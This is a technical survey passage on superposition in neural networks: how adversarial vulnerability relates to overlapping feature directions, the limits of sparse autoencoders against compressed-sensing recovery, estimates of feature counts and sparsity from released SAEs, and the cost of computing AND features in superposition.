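Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer severely restricted the networks, which classified only 59% of normal images correctly, compared with 89% with ten dimensions.

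Networks without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern under strong weight decay. As the decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations show what form successful attacks take, but not how much of a network's vulnerability comes from interference. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions for ten classes, where class directions overlapped by only 0.12 on average, so overlap between classes can't be the only cause. The features in these experiments were the output classes, whose directions appear in the final weights. Hidden features are harder to study because researchers first have to find their directions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and leave the largest current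 networks to future work.

Gorton and Lewis studied hidden layers in ResNet18, an image classifier, but had to rely on indirect measures. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the standard model at the same sparsity, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last of the four stages they examined, normal images activated 126 autoencoder features on average. An attack that takes many small steps raised this to 351, while a simpler single-step attack raised it only to 128.

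Both results fit the interference explanation, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, some of which could make its activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons. A direct test would vary the amount of superposition in a trained network while holding everything else fixed. Gorton and Lewis know of no way to do this outside toy models.

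## Do sparse autoencoders inherit the recovery guarantees?

The guarantees for basis pursuit do not carry over to the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that Gorton and Lewis used. An SAE looks like a practical form of compressed sensing because it estimates the dictionary and the feature values together, but its encoder makes only one pass over the activation vector, and the dictionary it learns may also be wrong.

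### The encoder as a single thresholding step

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector h into a list of feature values

ẑ = σ(Wh + b)

where W has one row per feature and σ is usually ReLU or TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies ẑ by a learned dictionary D to rebuild h. Training adjusts W, b and D so that Dẑ comes close to h while ẑ stays sparse.

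Sparse coding, the older method, has no encoder. For each h it searches for the z that minimizes

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where λ sets the penalty on the sum of absolute values. This is close to the noise-tolerant form of basis pursuit. Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) solves it by repeating one update:

z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(h − Dz))

The residual h − Dz is the part of h that the current estimate does not explain. The step size η is normally one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The function S moves every entry towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero if the entry would otherwise cross it.

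If z starts at zero, the first ISTA update gives S(ηDᵀh). For non-negative features, this is exactly a ReLU encoder with W = ηDᵀ and every bias equal to −ηλ. An SAE stops after this step, while ISTA computes the residual and keeps updating z. Vompa describes a ReLU encoder as learned ISTA without the refinement, and a TopK encoder as one learned hard-thresholding step.

Training can make W differ from Dᵀ, but each output of a ReLU encoder is still a linear probe followed by a bias and a ReLU. The lower bounds for linear read-outs therefore apply, including the minimum of about 9,706 dimensions for the running example. A TopK encoder's cut-off varies from input to input, so bounds for fixed thresholds don't cover it directly, although the encoder still ranks the features by a single set of inner products.

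### One refinement step

Without the residual, the largest inner product can belong to an inactive feature. Suppose three features lie along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and a fourth has the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3. If only the first two are active, each with value 1, then h = (1, 1, 0). Its inner products with the first three directions are 1, 1 and 0, and its inner product with the fourth is 1.155.

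Better encoder weights can't fix this for all pairs of features, as an averaging argument like the one Borobia and colleagues used shows. Three inputs each activate a different pair of the first three features, and their activation vectors average to 1.155 times the fourth feature's direction. Any probe and threshold that detect the fourth feature will therefore also give a false positive on at least one of these inputs.

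The table shows ISTA on h = (1, 1, 0), with η = 1/2 and a negligible penalty.

| Updates | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.529 |
| 30 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0 | 0.039 |
| True value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the first update, the residual is (0.167, 0.167, −0.333). Its last entry is negative because the fourth feature contributes to the third coordinate, where h is zero. The second update raises the first two features above the fourth, and later updates remove the fourth almost entirely.

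### Faster and greedier decoders

Thirty updates is a lot for four features. FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, adds momentum, so each update also continues in the direction of the previous one. After t updates, the objective is above its minimum by at most order 1/t². Learned ISTA (LISTA) turns the updates into the layers of a network and trains their matrices. Barin Pacela and colleagues report that LISTA with 10 to 20 layers matches FISTA with 100 or more updates.

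Iterative hard thresholding uses the same residual but keeps only the k largest entries after each update. Matching pursuit adds one feature at a time. It picks the feature whose direction has the largest inner product with the residual, sets that feature's value to the inner product, subtracts the feature's contribution from the residual and repeats.

Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit never revises a value or drops a feature. In the example above, it would choose the absent fourth feature first, with value 1.155, and finish with 0.333 for each of the two features that are present. Hard thresholding with k = 2 also gets stuck with the fourth feature and one of the first two. The example is hard because the fourth direction has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of the others, but it shows that iteration alone doesn't guarantee the right answer.

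### The gap from a fixed encoder

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) first argued that SAE encoders fall short of compressed sensing, in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Amortized inference means training one function to handle every input instead of solving a new problem for each. The amortization gap is the difference between the best sparse codes such a function can produce and those that unrestricted inference would find.

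An SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a non-linearity provably always has such a gap when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active. This holds even when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property and the layer is wide enough for compressed sensing to work.

The obstacle is the encoder's rank. Suppose a ReLU encoder returned exact values for every pair of active features. A positive ReLU output equals its input, so the probe for feature i would have to return that feature's value, zᵢ, whatever the value of the other active feature. The probe's inner product would then be 1 with feature i's direction and 0 with every other feature's direction. The n-by-n matrix of these inner products would be the identity, which has rank n, but a layer with d dimensions allows rank d at most, so the encoder cannot do this when n is greater than d. The argument fails if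 only one feature is active at a time, because ReLU can then set negative interference to zero.

The theorem shows that the gap exists, but not how large it is. Small errors in the feature values count as a gap even if the encoder identifies every active feature. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive and well trained enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

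O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active. They scored each method by matching learned features to true ones and averaging the correlations between their values, so a perfect score is 1. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder, and sparse coding, which optimizes the values separately for each input, scored highest. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding beat the others by over 10%. The gap was larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

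O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on one layer of GPT-2 Small and asked GPT-4o to describe 500 features from each. A second copy of GPT-4o used the descriptions to predict when the features would be active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for the SAE and for an iterative sparse-coding method, and 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer. The extra computation in the hidden layer helped here, but the extra computation from iteration did not. They suspect that they had not tuned the iterative method well enough.

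### Encoders on Qwen3-4B and CLIP

Vompa compared single-step, hard-thresholding and matching-pursuit encoders on two larger models, the language model Qwen3-4B and the image encoder CLIP. Each SAE had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions and could use 32 features at once. Vompa replaced each model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the loss rose.

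| Encoder | Added loss, Qwen3-4B | Added loss, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, no refinement | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 steps | 0.098 | 0.029 |
| Hard thresholding, 8 steps | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 steps | 0.132 | 0.026 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.041 | 0.020 |

On CLIP, every form of refinement cut the added loss by roughly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut it by more than half, but 16 steps of hard thresholding left it higher than with no refinement. Those 16 steps take as much computation as the 32 steps of matching pursuit, so the amount of computation doesn't explain the difference.

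Vompa explains this by the sizes of the active features. In the language model, a few are very large and the rest fall off steeply, while in CLIP they are more even. Matching pursuit suits a steep distribution because it subtracts the largest features before estimating the small ones.

Suppose two unit feature directions have an inner product of 0.1 and their features have values 10 and 1. A single-step read-out that uses the feature directions as probes gives 2 for the weak feature, twice its true value. Matching pursuit estimates the strong feature first, at 10.1, and subtracts its contribution, which gives 0.99 for the weak one. If both values are 1, the single-step read-out gives 1.1 for each, so the subtraction makes little difference.

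The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The feature sizes come from the trained SAEs, and Vompa notes that matching pursuit itself favours steeply falling values. Each encoder was also trained with its own dictionary, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better inference from that of better directions. A low added loss shows that the reconstruction keeps what the model needs, but an SAE can achieve this without finding the model's own features.

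### Values and directions

The restricted isometry property helps only a decoder that already has the dictionary. Finding the dictionary is a separate problem, as Shi and colleagues also stress, and accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has solved it. An SAE with 2d features and no limit on sparsity can rebuild every activation vector exactly, by using one feature for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. This solution is the same whatever the real features are, so the information needed to find them must come from sparsity. Klindt and colleagues argue that networks trained for classification recover the underlying features up to a linear transformation, and that sparse coding is then needed to separate them.

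### Tests on unfamiliar combinations

Barin Pacela and colleagues tested the two problems separately, on synthetic data whose true dictionary they knew. Each input had up to k active features with values between 0 and 1, mixed by a random matrix into fewer dimensions. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A method that had learned to recognize the first feature by the features that accompanied it in training would therefore fail.

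FISTA with the true dictionary served as the reference, called the oracle. With 10 active features out of 50 to 10,000, its correlation score was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. A simple classifier used its output to predict whether the first feature was above 0.5, and was right about 97% of the time on new combinations. The layer therefore contained enough information at every size tested.

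The SAEs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.5. Their scores stayed low even when the layer had more than enough dimensions for FISTA to work, and more training data hardly helped. Conventional dictionary learning alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary. With 100 features, its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the training samples increased from 100 to 1,000. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 samples. The JumpReLU SAE, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

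An experiment to find the cause kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. This should have brought the scores close to the oracle's if the single-step encoder were the main problem, but they stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the original encoder. Starting FISTA from the encoder's output made no difference after 100 updates. Conventional dictionary learning scored 0.75 to 0.95 on problems small enough for it to work.

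With 5,000 features, the best setting of a different sparsity penalty raised the score of some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the oracle. The learned vectors had about the right lengths, and correcting the lengths changed nothing, so the error was in their directions.

TopK was an exception on small problems. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and it scored about 0.87 on new combinations. Conventional dictionary learning reached 0.94 within five rounds when it started from TopK's dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 features the advantage disappeared, and only about 3% of the features that TopK activated were correct.

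These results are compatible with those of O'Neill and colleagues, because better inference helps much more when the dictionary is good than when it is wrong. Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the main bottleneck.

Conventional dictionary learning also failed at large sizes, where its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. This may reflect a lack of data, because the test used only 5,000 training samples and each feature was active in about five of them on average. By comparison, the GPT-2 experiment of O'Neill and colleagues used 406 million tokens for 16,896 SAE features. A lack of data can't explain the poor results of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs with 100 features, because those results persisted when data were plentiful.

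### When the data determine the dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives conditions under which only one dictionary is possible. Each activation vector must equal Az exactly, where A is the dictionary and z is non-negative and k-sparse. The dictionary must satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property at order 2k. The inputs must also be rich, meaning that every set of k features occurs together, with values varied enough that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of those values.

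Under these conditions, no dictionary that fits the activations exactly can have a smaller k. If it has fewer features than the original, it must use at least 2k of them on some inputs. If it has the same number of features and the same k, it is the original dictionary with its features in a different order.

The paper illustrates this with a made-up word, "sidewalktree", for someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk. The word saves space until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk, which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

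Richness is hard to meet because no collection of texts could include more than a tiny share of the 10⁴⁴² possible sets of active features in the running example. Many of those sets could never occur, since they combine features that exclude each other. No method can separate two features that always occur together in fixed proportion.

A milder exception arises when one feature implies another, as "jazz" implies "music". The sum

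z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − ca₁)

has the same value for every c, and both sides use two features. If feature 2 is never active without feature 1, any positive c gives another valid dictionary. The direction for "jazz" is then ambiguous, but the inputs on which each feature is active stay the same.

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the features and fit the data only approximately. If such a dictionary of size m uses the right k and has nearly the lowest possible error for its size, it recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features after the m-th most common. If frequencies fall as the inverse square of rank, this guarantees recovery of on the order of √m features. No theorem ensures that training an SAE finds such a dictionary.

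The paper tested the theory on SAEs trained on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the principal components of the same activations shared at most 15%.

This much agreement would be hard to explain if SAE directions were arbitrary. But SAEs trained in the same way could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that these are the model's own directions. In tests on synthetic data, which can reveal such mistakes, Barin Pacela and colleagues often found wrong directions.

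### Right directions, wrong values

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that even an SAE that finds the true directions can return the wrong values. They analysed an SAE that has no biases or sparsity penalty and whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions. When features share dimensions in opposite pairs, for instance, the true dictionary minimizes the SAE's reconstruction error, but the feature values come out too small or as zero.

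In one example, three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation vector is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the weakest feature appears strongest. Basis pursuit would give the same answer, because the activation vector contains only the difference between the second and third features' values.

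Their other example, which uses the three evenly spaced directions in a plane, does show a fault in the encoder. When the features have values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No decoder could recover the true values, but basis pursuit restricted to non-negative values would keep the second feature, returning 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input with any active feature has just one. They also assume that no two directions have a positive inner product. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this, which is 8,192 when d is 4,096, so the result doesn't apply to the million features of the running example. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error so that coordinates mixing more features count less, which improved recovery in their experiments.

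Shi and colleagues also cite positive results, including a recovery guarantee for one SAE variant under a specific model of how activations arise. Applying any of these theorems to a language model requires evidence that the language model meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Can a transformer decode iteratively?

The limits on SAE encoders don't necessarily apply to the network itself, which can refine an estimate over many layers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out an algorithm like LISTA. Each additional layer reduces the error by roughly a constant factor. In their experiments, trained transformers did much better than standard iterative algorithms and about as well as learned ones built for a single measurement matrix.

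In their task, however, the prompt contains the rows of the measurement matrix and the measurements, and the transformer has to predict the next measurement. It solves a sparse recovery problem given in its input. Decoding its own activations would be a different task, because the dictionary would have to be in its weights.

A layer that performed one ISTA update directly would also need about one neuron per feature, or a million in the running example. Vompa takes the result of Liu and colleagues to mean that language models could store features too densely for an SAE encoder to read, but calls the connection to how these models work speculative.

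## What are n, k and d in trained language models?

The bounds so far take n, k and d as given. In a real model, only d is easy to find, because a layer's width is part of the model's design. Estimates of n and k usually come from SAEs, but whoever trains an SAE chooses its dictionary size and largely determines how many of its features are active.

### Figures from released SAEs

Two recent releases cover every layer of several open language models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team at Alibaba, 2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares training methods on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The table also includes two dictionaries from 2024, one for GPT-4 from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues) and one for Claude 3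 Sonnet from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues).

| Model | Layer width | Dictionary size | Active features | k ln(n/k) | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | 359 or 649 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | 370 or 671 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | 718 | – |
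| Gemma 3, largest dictionaries | depends on model | 1 million | 10 to 150 | 115 to 1,320 | plotted only |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 3,072 | about 32 | 146 | 4–16% |
| GPT-4 (2024) | not published | 16 million | 128 | 1,500 | about 23% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | not published | 34 million | under 300 | up to 3,490 | at most 35% |

The GPT-4 row uses k = 128, one of the settings Gao and colleagues tested. Its unexplained variance comes from a formula they fitted to GPT-4 SAEs of different sizes.

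Every known width in the table is well above k ln(n/k). The tightest case is the Qwen layer with 2,048 dimensions and 131,072 features, which is nearly three times as wide as the formula requires. Basis pursuit would typically need about 980 dimensions with a random dictionary of that size.

Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet's layers. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum discussion, contains guesses of about 8,200 and 12,000. Either width would be enough for basis pursuit, which would typically need about 5,260 dimensions for 34 million features with 300 active.

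Barin Pacela and colleagues assume 50 active features and conclude that dictionaries of 16 and 34 million features are feasible in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and that enlarging a dictionary is "essentially free". But with 300 active features, the larger dictionary would need almost 7,000 dimensions by their formula, 2k ln(n/k).

The value of k matters even more for linear read-outs. By the leverage bound of Borobia and colleagues, 65,536 features with 100 active need more than 8,500 dimensions for a fixed linear probe to read each one correctly on every input. With 50 active, the bound falls to about 2,300. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, the bound therefore rules out such a read-out at the *Qwen-Scope* setting of k = 100, but not at k = 50.

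### The experimenter sets k

*Qwen-Scope* trains some TopK SAEs that keep 50 features active on every token and others that keep 100, and these numbers can't both be the network's own k.

McDougall and colleagues control k less directly. Their training adds the penalty

λ(2/L)(a − L)²

where a is the number of active features, L is the target and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For some layers they released SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150. With a million features, k ln(n/k) then ranges from 115 to 1,320 for the same activations. Templeton and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the feature values, so their figure of under 300 depends on the strength they chose for that penalty.

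Reconstruction error does not determine which of these settings is correct. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could also reconstruct every possible activation vector with k = 1 by giving each its own direction, but we would learn nothing from it about the network's features.

Increasing k has mixed effects on other measures of quality. In tests by Gao and colleagues, it made features harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens, but it also made the effects of removing a single feature more concentrated. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong number of active features learns incorrect feature directions.

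### Dictionary size is not a feature count

A larger dictionary can find features that a smaller one misses, but it can also split one feature into several narrower ones. McDougall and colleagues list both this splitting and how much SAEs miss among the open problems.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Of these features, 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The live count was still rising at the largest size, so these dictionaries don't show where n might level off. The share of dead features also depends on the training method, since Gao and colleagues reduced it to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million features.

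An error in n has little effect on the bound. Counting only the live features in the largest Claude dictionary reduces n by 65%, but it reduces k ln(n/k) only from 3,490 to 3,170.

The learned directions are also uncertain. In *Beyond SAEs*, an SAE based on matching pursuit left only 4% of the variance unexplained, the best result at about 32 active features, but 874 of its 3,072 directions were duplicates. On one measure of agreement between training runs, it scored 0.51 and TopK scored 0.78. The two methods scored the same on the other measure. Shi and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

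### What the unexplained part may contain

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted has an error floor that adding more features does not remove. At k = 128 and 16 million features, it predicts that 23% of the variance remains unexplained, including 18 percentage points from the floor. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from unstructured noise or from other kinds of structure in the activations.

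The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE still scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues consider that measure too lenient, because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much.

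Weak features could make up some of the missing part. Suppose an SAE finds 100 nearly orthogonal features, each with value 1, and these account for 80% of an activation vector's squared length. Another 400 features with value 0.25 could account for the remaining 20%, in which case the true k would be 500. The next table shows how a larger k changes the running example, with n still at one million.

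| True k | k ln(n/k) | Dimensions basis pursuit typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 920 | 1,325 |
| 200 | 1,700 | 2,410 |
| 300 | 2,430 | 3,410 |
| 500 | 3,800 | 5,250 |
| 1,000 | 6,910 | 9,350 |

If the true k is 500, five times the SAE's value, then k ln(n/k) is 3,800. This is less than the example's 4,096 dimensions, but basis pursuit still typically fails.

A decoder that needs only the 100 strong features could treat the rest as noise. If that noise were Gaussian, with a quarter of the signal's power, identifying the strong features would take at least about 1,270 dimensions by Shannon's formula. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends on what the unexplained part contains and how much of it the network uses, as well as on its size.

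### An entropy-based count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that depends less on dictionary size. They add up the absolute values of each SAE feature over many inputs and divide by the total for all features. This gives each feature a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

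F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is 1,000 if 1,000 features have equal shares, and much lower if a few of them account for most of the total. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

To validate the measure, they trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values from the toy models' weights, then trained SAEs on the activations and estimated the same quantity from the SAEs alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. This shows that the measure ranks small models correctly, but the counts themselves could still be wrong.

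They also used a small network trained on a task with a known structure to check whether the count levels off as the dictionary grows. The count leveled off when the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but with a weak penalty it kept rising as features split. The count therefore still depends on the penalty the experimenter chooses.

In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 SAE features became active at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, while a figure caption gives 10,000. Both numbers are far below 21,000 because the measure gives little weight to rare features. For example, if 1,000 common features share 99% of the total activation and a million rare ones share the remaining 1%, the effective number of features, F, is only about 1,130, although n in the compressed-sensing bounds would be 1,001,000.

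F does not measure k either. A thousand equally used features give F = 1,000 whether they appear one at a time or all at once, but they are far harder to decode when they appear all at once.

Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks under the same SAE settings. In one such comparison, adversarial training (training image classifiers on attacked inputs) roughly doubled F in some two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. These results complicate the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition.

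### Do learned directions overlap like random ones?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlaps between token vectors in the language-model heads of four model families with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The head is the matrix that converts the final activation vector into a score for each token, using one vector per token. After scaling these vectors to length 1, they found that the mean squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

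Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the result is compatible with random-like geometry. But mean squared overlap can be proportional to 1/d and still be larger than it is for random directions. The input embeddings that Luisto measured in the smallest GPT-2 have an average cosine similarity of 0.27, which implies a mean squared overlap of at least 0.073, compared with 0.0013 for random directions in 768 dimensions.

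Liu and colleagues also fitted the models' prediction loss to a constant plus a term proportional to 1/dᵃ and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They connect loss to overlap through their version of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which loss falls roughly as 1/d when the model represents all features and interference causes most of the error. An exponent near 1 is consistent with this toy model, but the evidence is indirect because larger language models are usually deeper as well as wider.

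Tokens are also an imperfect substitute for features. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, far fewer than the largest SAE dictionaries. The vectors in the head are probes that read from the activation vector, so they need not match the feature directions.

In the toy models that Liu and colleagues trained, common features had overlaps close to the Welch bound, but rare features overlapped more, in some cases almost completely. A worst-case guarantee would fail for those rare features even if the average overlap looked random.

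### Dominant directions and multi-dimensional features

Real activation vectors can also vary widely in length. The Qwen Team excluded vectors of extreme length from SAE training because they made the training unstable. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of an input. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) cites work on the related problems of "rogue dimensions", which obscure the quality of a model's representations, and "dimensional collapse" in the outputs of attention layers.

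Explained variance can be misleading when a few directions carry much of the variance. For example, if an SAE perfectly reproduces a direction that carries half of the variance but leaves 10% of the total unexplained, it has missed 20% of the variance in the other directions. The effective width may also be smaller than d, because noise can overwhelm the dimensions with little variance.

The equation h = Az also assumes that each feature needs only one number. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found circular representations of concepts related to time. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and Bereska and colleagues cite the finding as a challenge to the assumption.

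An SAE can represent the same circular feature in ways that give different values of n and k. Four directions, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can reproduce every point on the circle exactly with at most two active at once, which adds 4 to n and up to 2 to k. With 32 evenly spaced directions, the SAE can come within 10% of every point with only one active, which adds 32 to n and 1 to k.

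Two-dimensional features do not necessarily double the required width. In the proof by Baraniuk and colleagues, one term counts the possible supports and another covers the values on each support. If every feature has two dimensions and the decoder knows which directions belong together, only the second term doubles.

### Substitutes for the restricted isometry property

Computing the RIP constants of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers use substitutes. One is the condition that any 2k directions are linearly independent, but Barin Pacela and colleagues note that this is usually intractable to check too.

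Showing that a dictionary violates the RIP is much easier than proving that it satisfies it, because one pair of nearly identical directions is enough. In *Beyond SAEs*, the ReLU dictionary for Pythia-160M had 247 duplicates and the TopK dictionary had 15, so neither is likely to satisfy a useful version of the RIP. The Matryoshka SAE produced almost no duplicates, but larger groups of its directions could still be close to linearly dependent. The leverage calculation by Borobia and colleagues is also a practical test of trained dictionaries, but it applies to linear read-outs, not to sparse recovery in general.

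*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits each direction in the dictionary to a few coordinates, fixed before training according to an expander graph, a pattern in which small groups of directions share few coordinates. The experiments used a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia-70M and 4,096 features. As an offline check, they included compressed-sensing decoders such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which recalculates all the selected values whenever it adds a feature. If such a decoder reconstructs an activation vector well, a good sparse description exists, but another equally sparse one may fit just as well.

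A more direct substitute would be to test sets of features that are active together on real text. For 200 features, this means computing the eigenvalues of a 200-by-200 matrix of inner products, which is quick. If the eigenvalues are all close to 1, the dictionary nearly preserves the length of any vector that uses only those features. Repeating the test on many inputs would cover the combinations that usually occur, but not every combination included in a worst-case guarantee. The test would also apply only to the SAE's dictionary, which may differ from the network's own.

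## How much more does it cost to compute new features than to store them?

The bounds so far concern features that an activation vector already contains. A network must also compute new ones. For example, one layer might represent "this text is in French" and "this text mentions a dog", and a later layer might have to compute "this is a French text that mentions a dog", which is the AND of the two.

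Recovery bounds do not determine what computing new features requires. Computation is easier than recovery in one respect, because a layer need not reconstruct its input and can ignore features it does not use. But the layer has a limited number of neurons, must keep interference from growing, and must produce output that the next layer can read.

Most theoretical work on this question studies ANDs of two binary features. A single neuron can compute one of these ANDs exactly, using ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. At one neuron per AND, computing every pairwise AND of a million features would take about 500 billion neurons.

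### Reading ANDs from overlapping directions

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Ball and the Box* how many dimensions the input needs if every pairwise AND has its own neuron, however many neurons that takes. With a random dictionary, the error in each feature's reading again has standard deviation σ = √(k/d). The neuron for an AND adds two such readings, and the sum should be 2 if both features are active and 1 or 0 otherwise.

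The hardest case compares the two lowest readings of active features with the highest reading of an active feature plus the highest reading of an inactive one. Suppose the largest errors are about λ₁ standard deviations among the active features and λ₀ among the inactive ones. One threshold can then serve every pair if

2 − 2σλ₁ > 1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀), or equivalently d > k(3λ₁ + λ₀)²

Reading the features one at a time requires only d > k(λ₁ + λ₀)². In the running example, λ₁ is about 2.3 and λ₀ about 4.8, so the ANDs need about 13,800 dimensions and the features about 5,000. At these widths, most inputs still cause at least one error. The formulas of Li and colleagues suggest that getting every AND right on 99% of inputs takes roughly twice as many dimensions.

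The 500 billion ANDs need less than three times as many dimensions as the million features because they all reuse the same million readings. One bad reading makes many ANDs wrong, but adding more ANDs does not create more bad readings. For typical inputs, the number of dimensions needed is still of order k log n. It rises to order k² log n if the neurons must be right for every possible set of active features.

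The outputs are a bigger problem, because 100 active inputs make 4,950 of the pairwise ANDs true. For 4,950 active features out of 500 billion, k log(n/k) is about 91,000, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions is too small to pass them all on. A network of this size could compute only some of the ANDs, with few of them true at once. Other content in the activation vector also adds interference. Li and colleagues calculate that the required width quadruples if the features being read make up a quarter of the total activity.

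A non-linear code could be far smaller. If the features are numbered from 1 to n, the code can store the coefficients of a polynomial P(y), the product of (y − i)² over the active features i. Then P(i) + P(j) is 0 if features i and j are both active, and at least 1 otherwise. This sum is linear in P's coefficients, so one threshold neuron can compute each AND from 2k coefficients. In the running example that is only 200 numbers, but some could be as large as 10¹²⁰⁰. The k log n requirement is therefore specific to codes in which each feature adds a fixed random direction.

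### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that the ANDs can also share neurons. Each neuron in the construction connects to a random subset of the features and becomes active when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two features, you average the neurons that connect to both.

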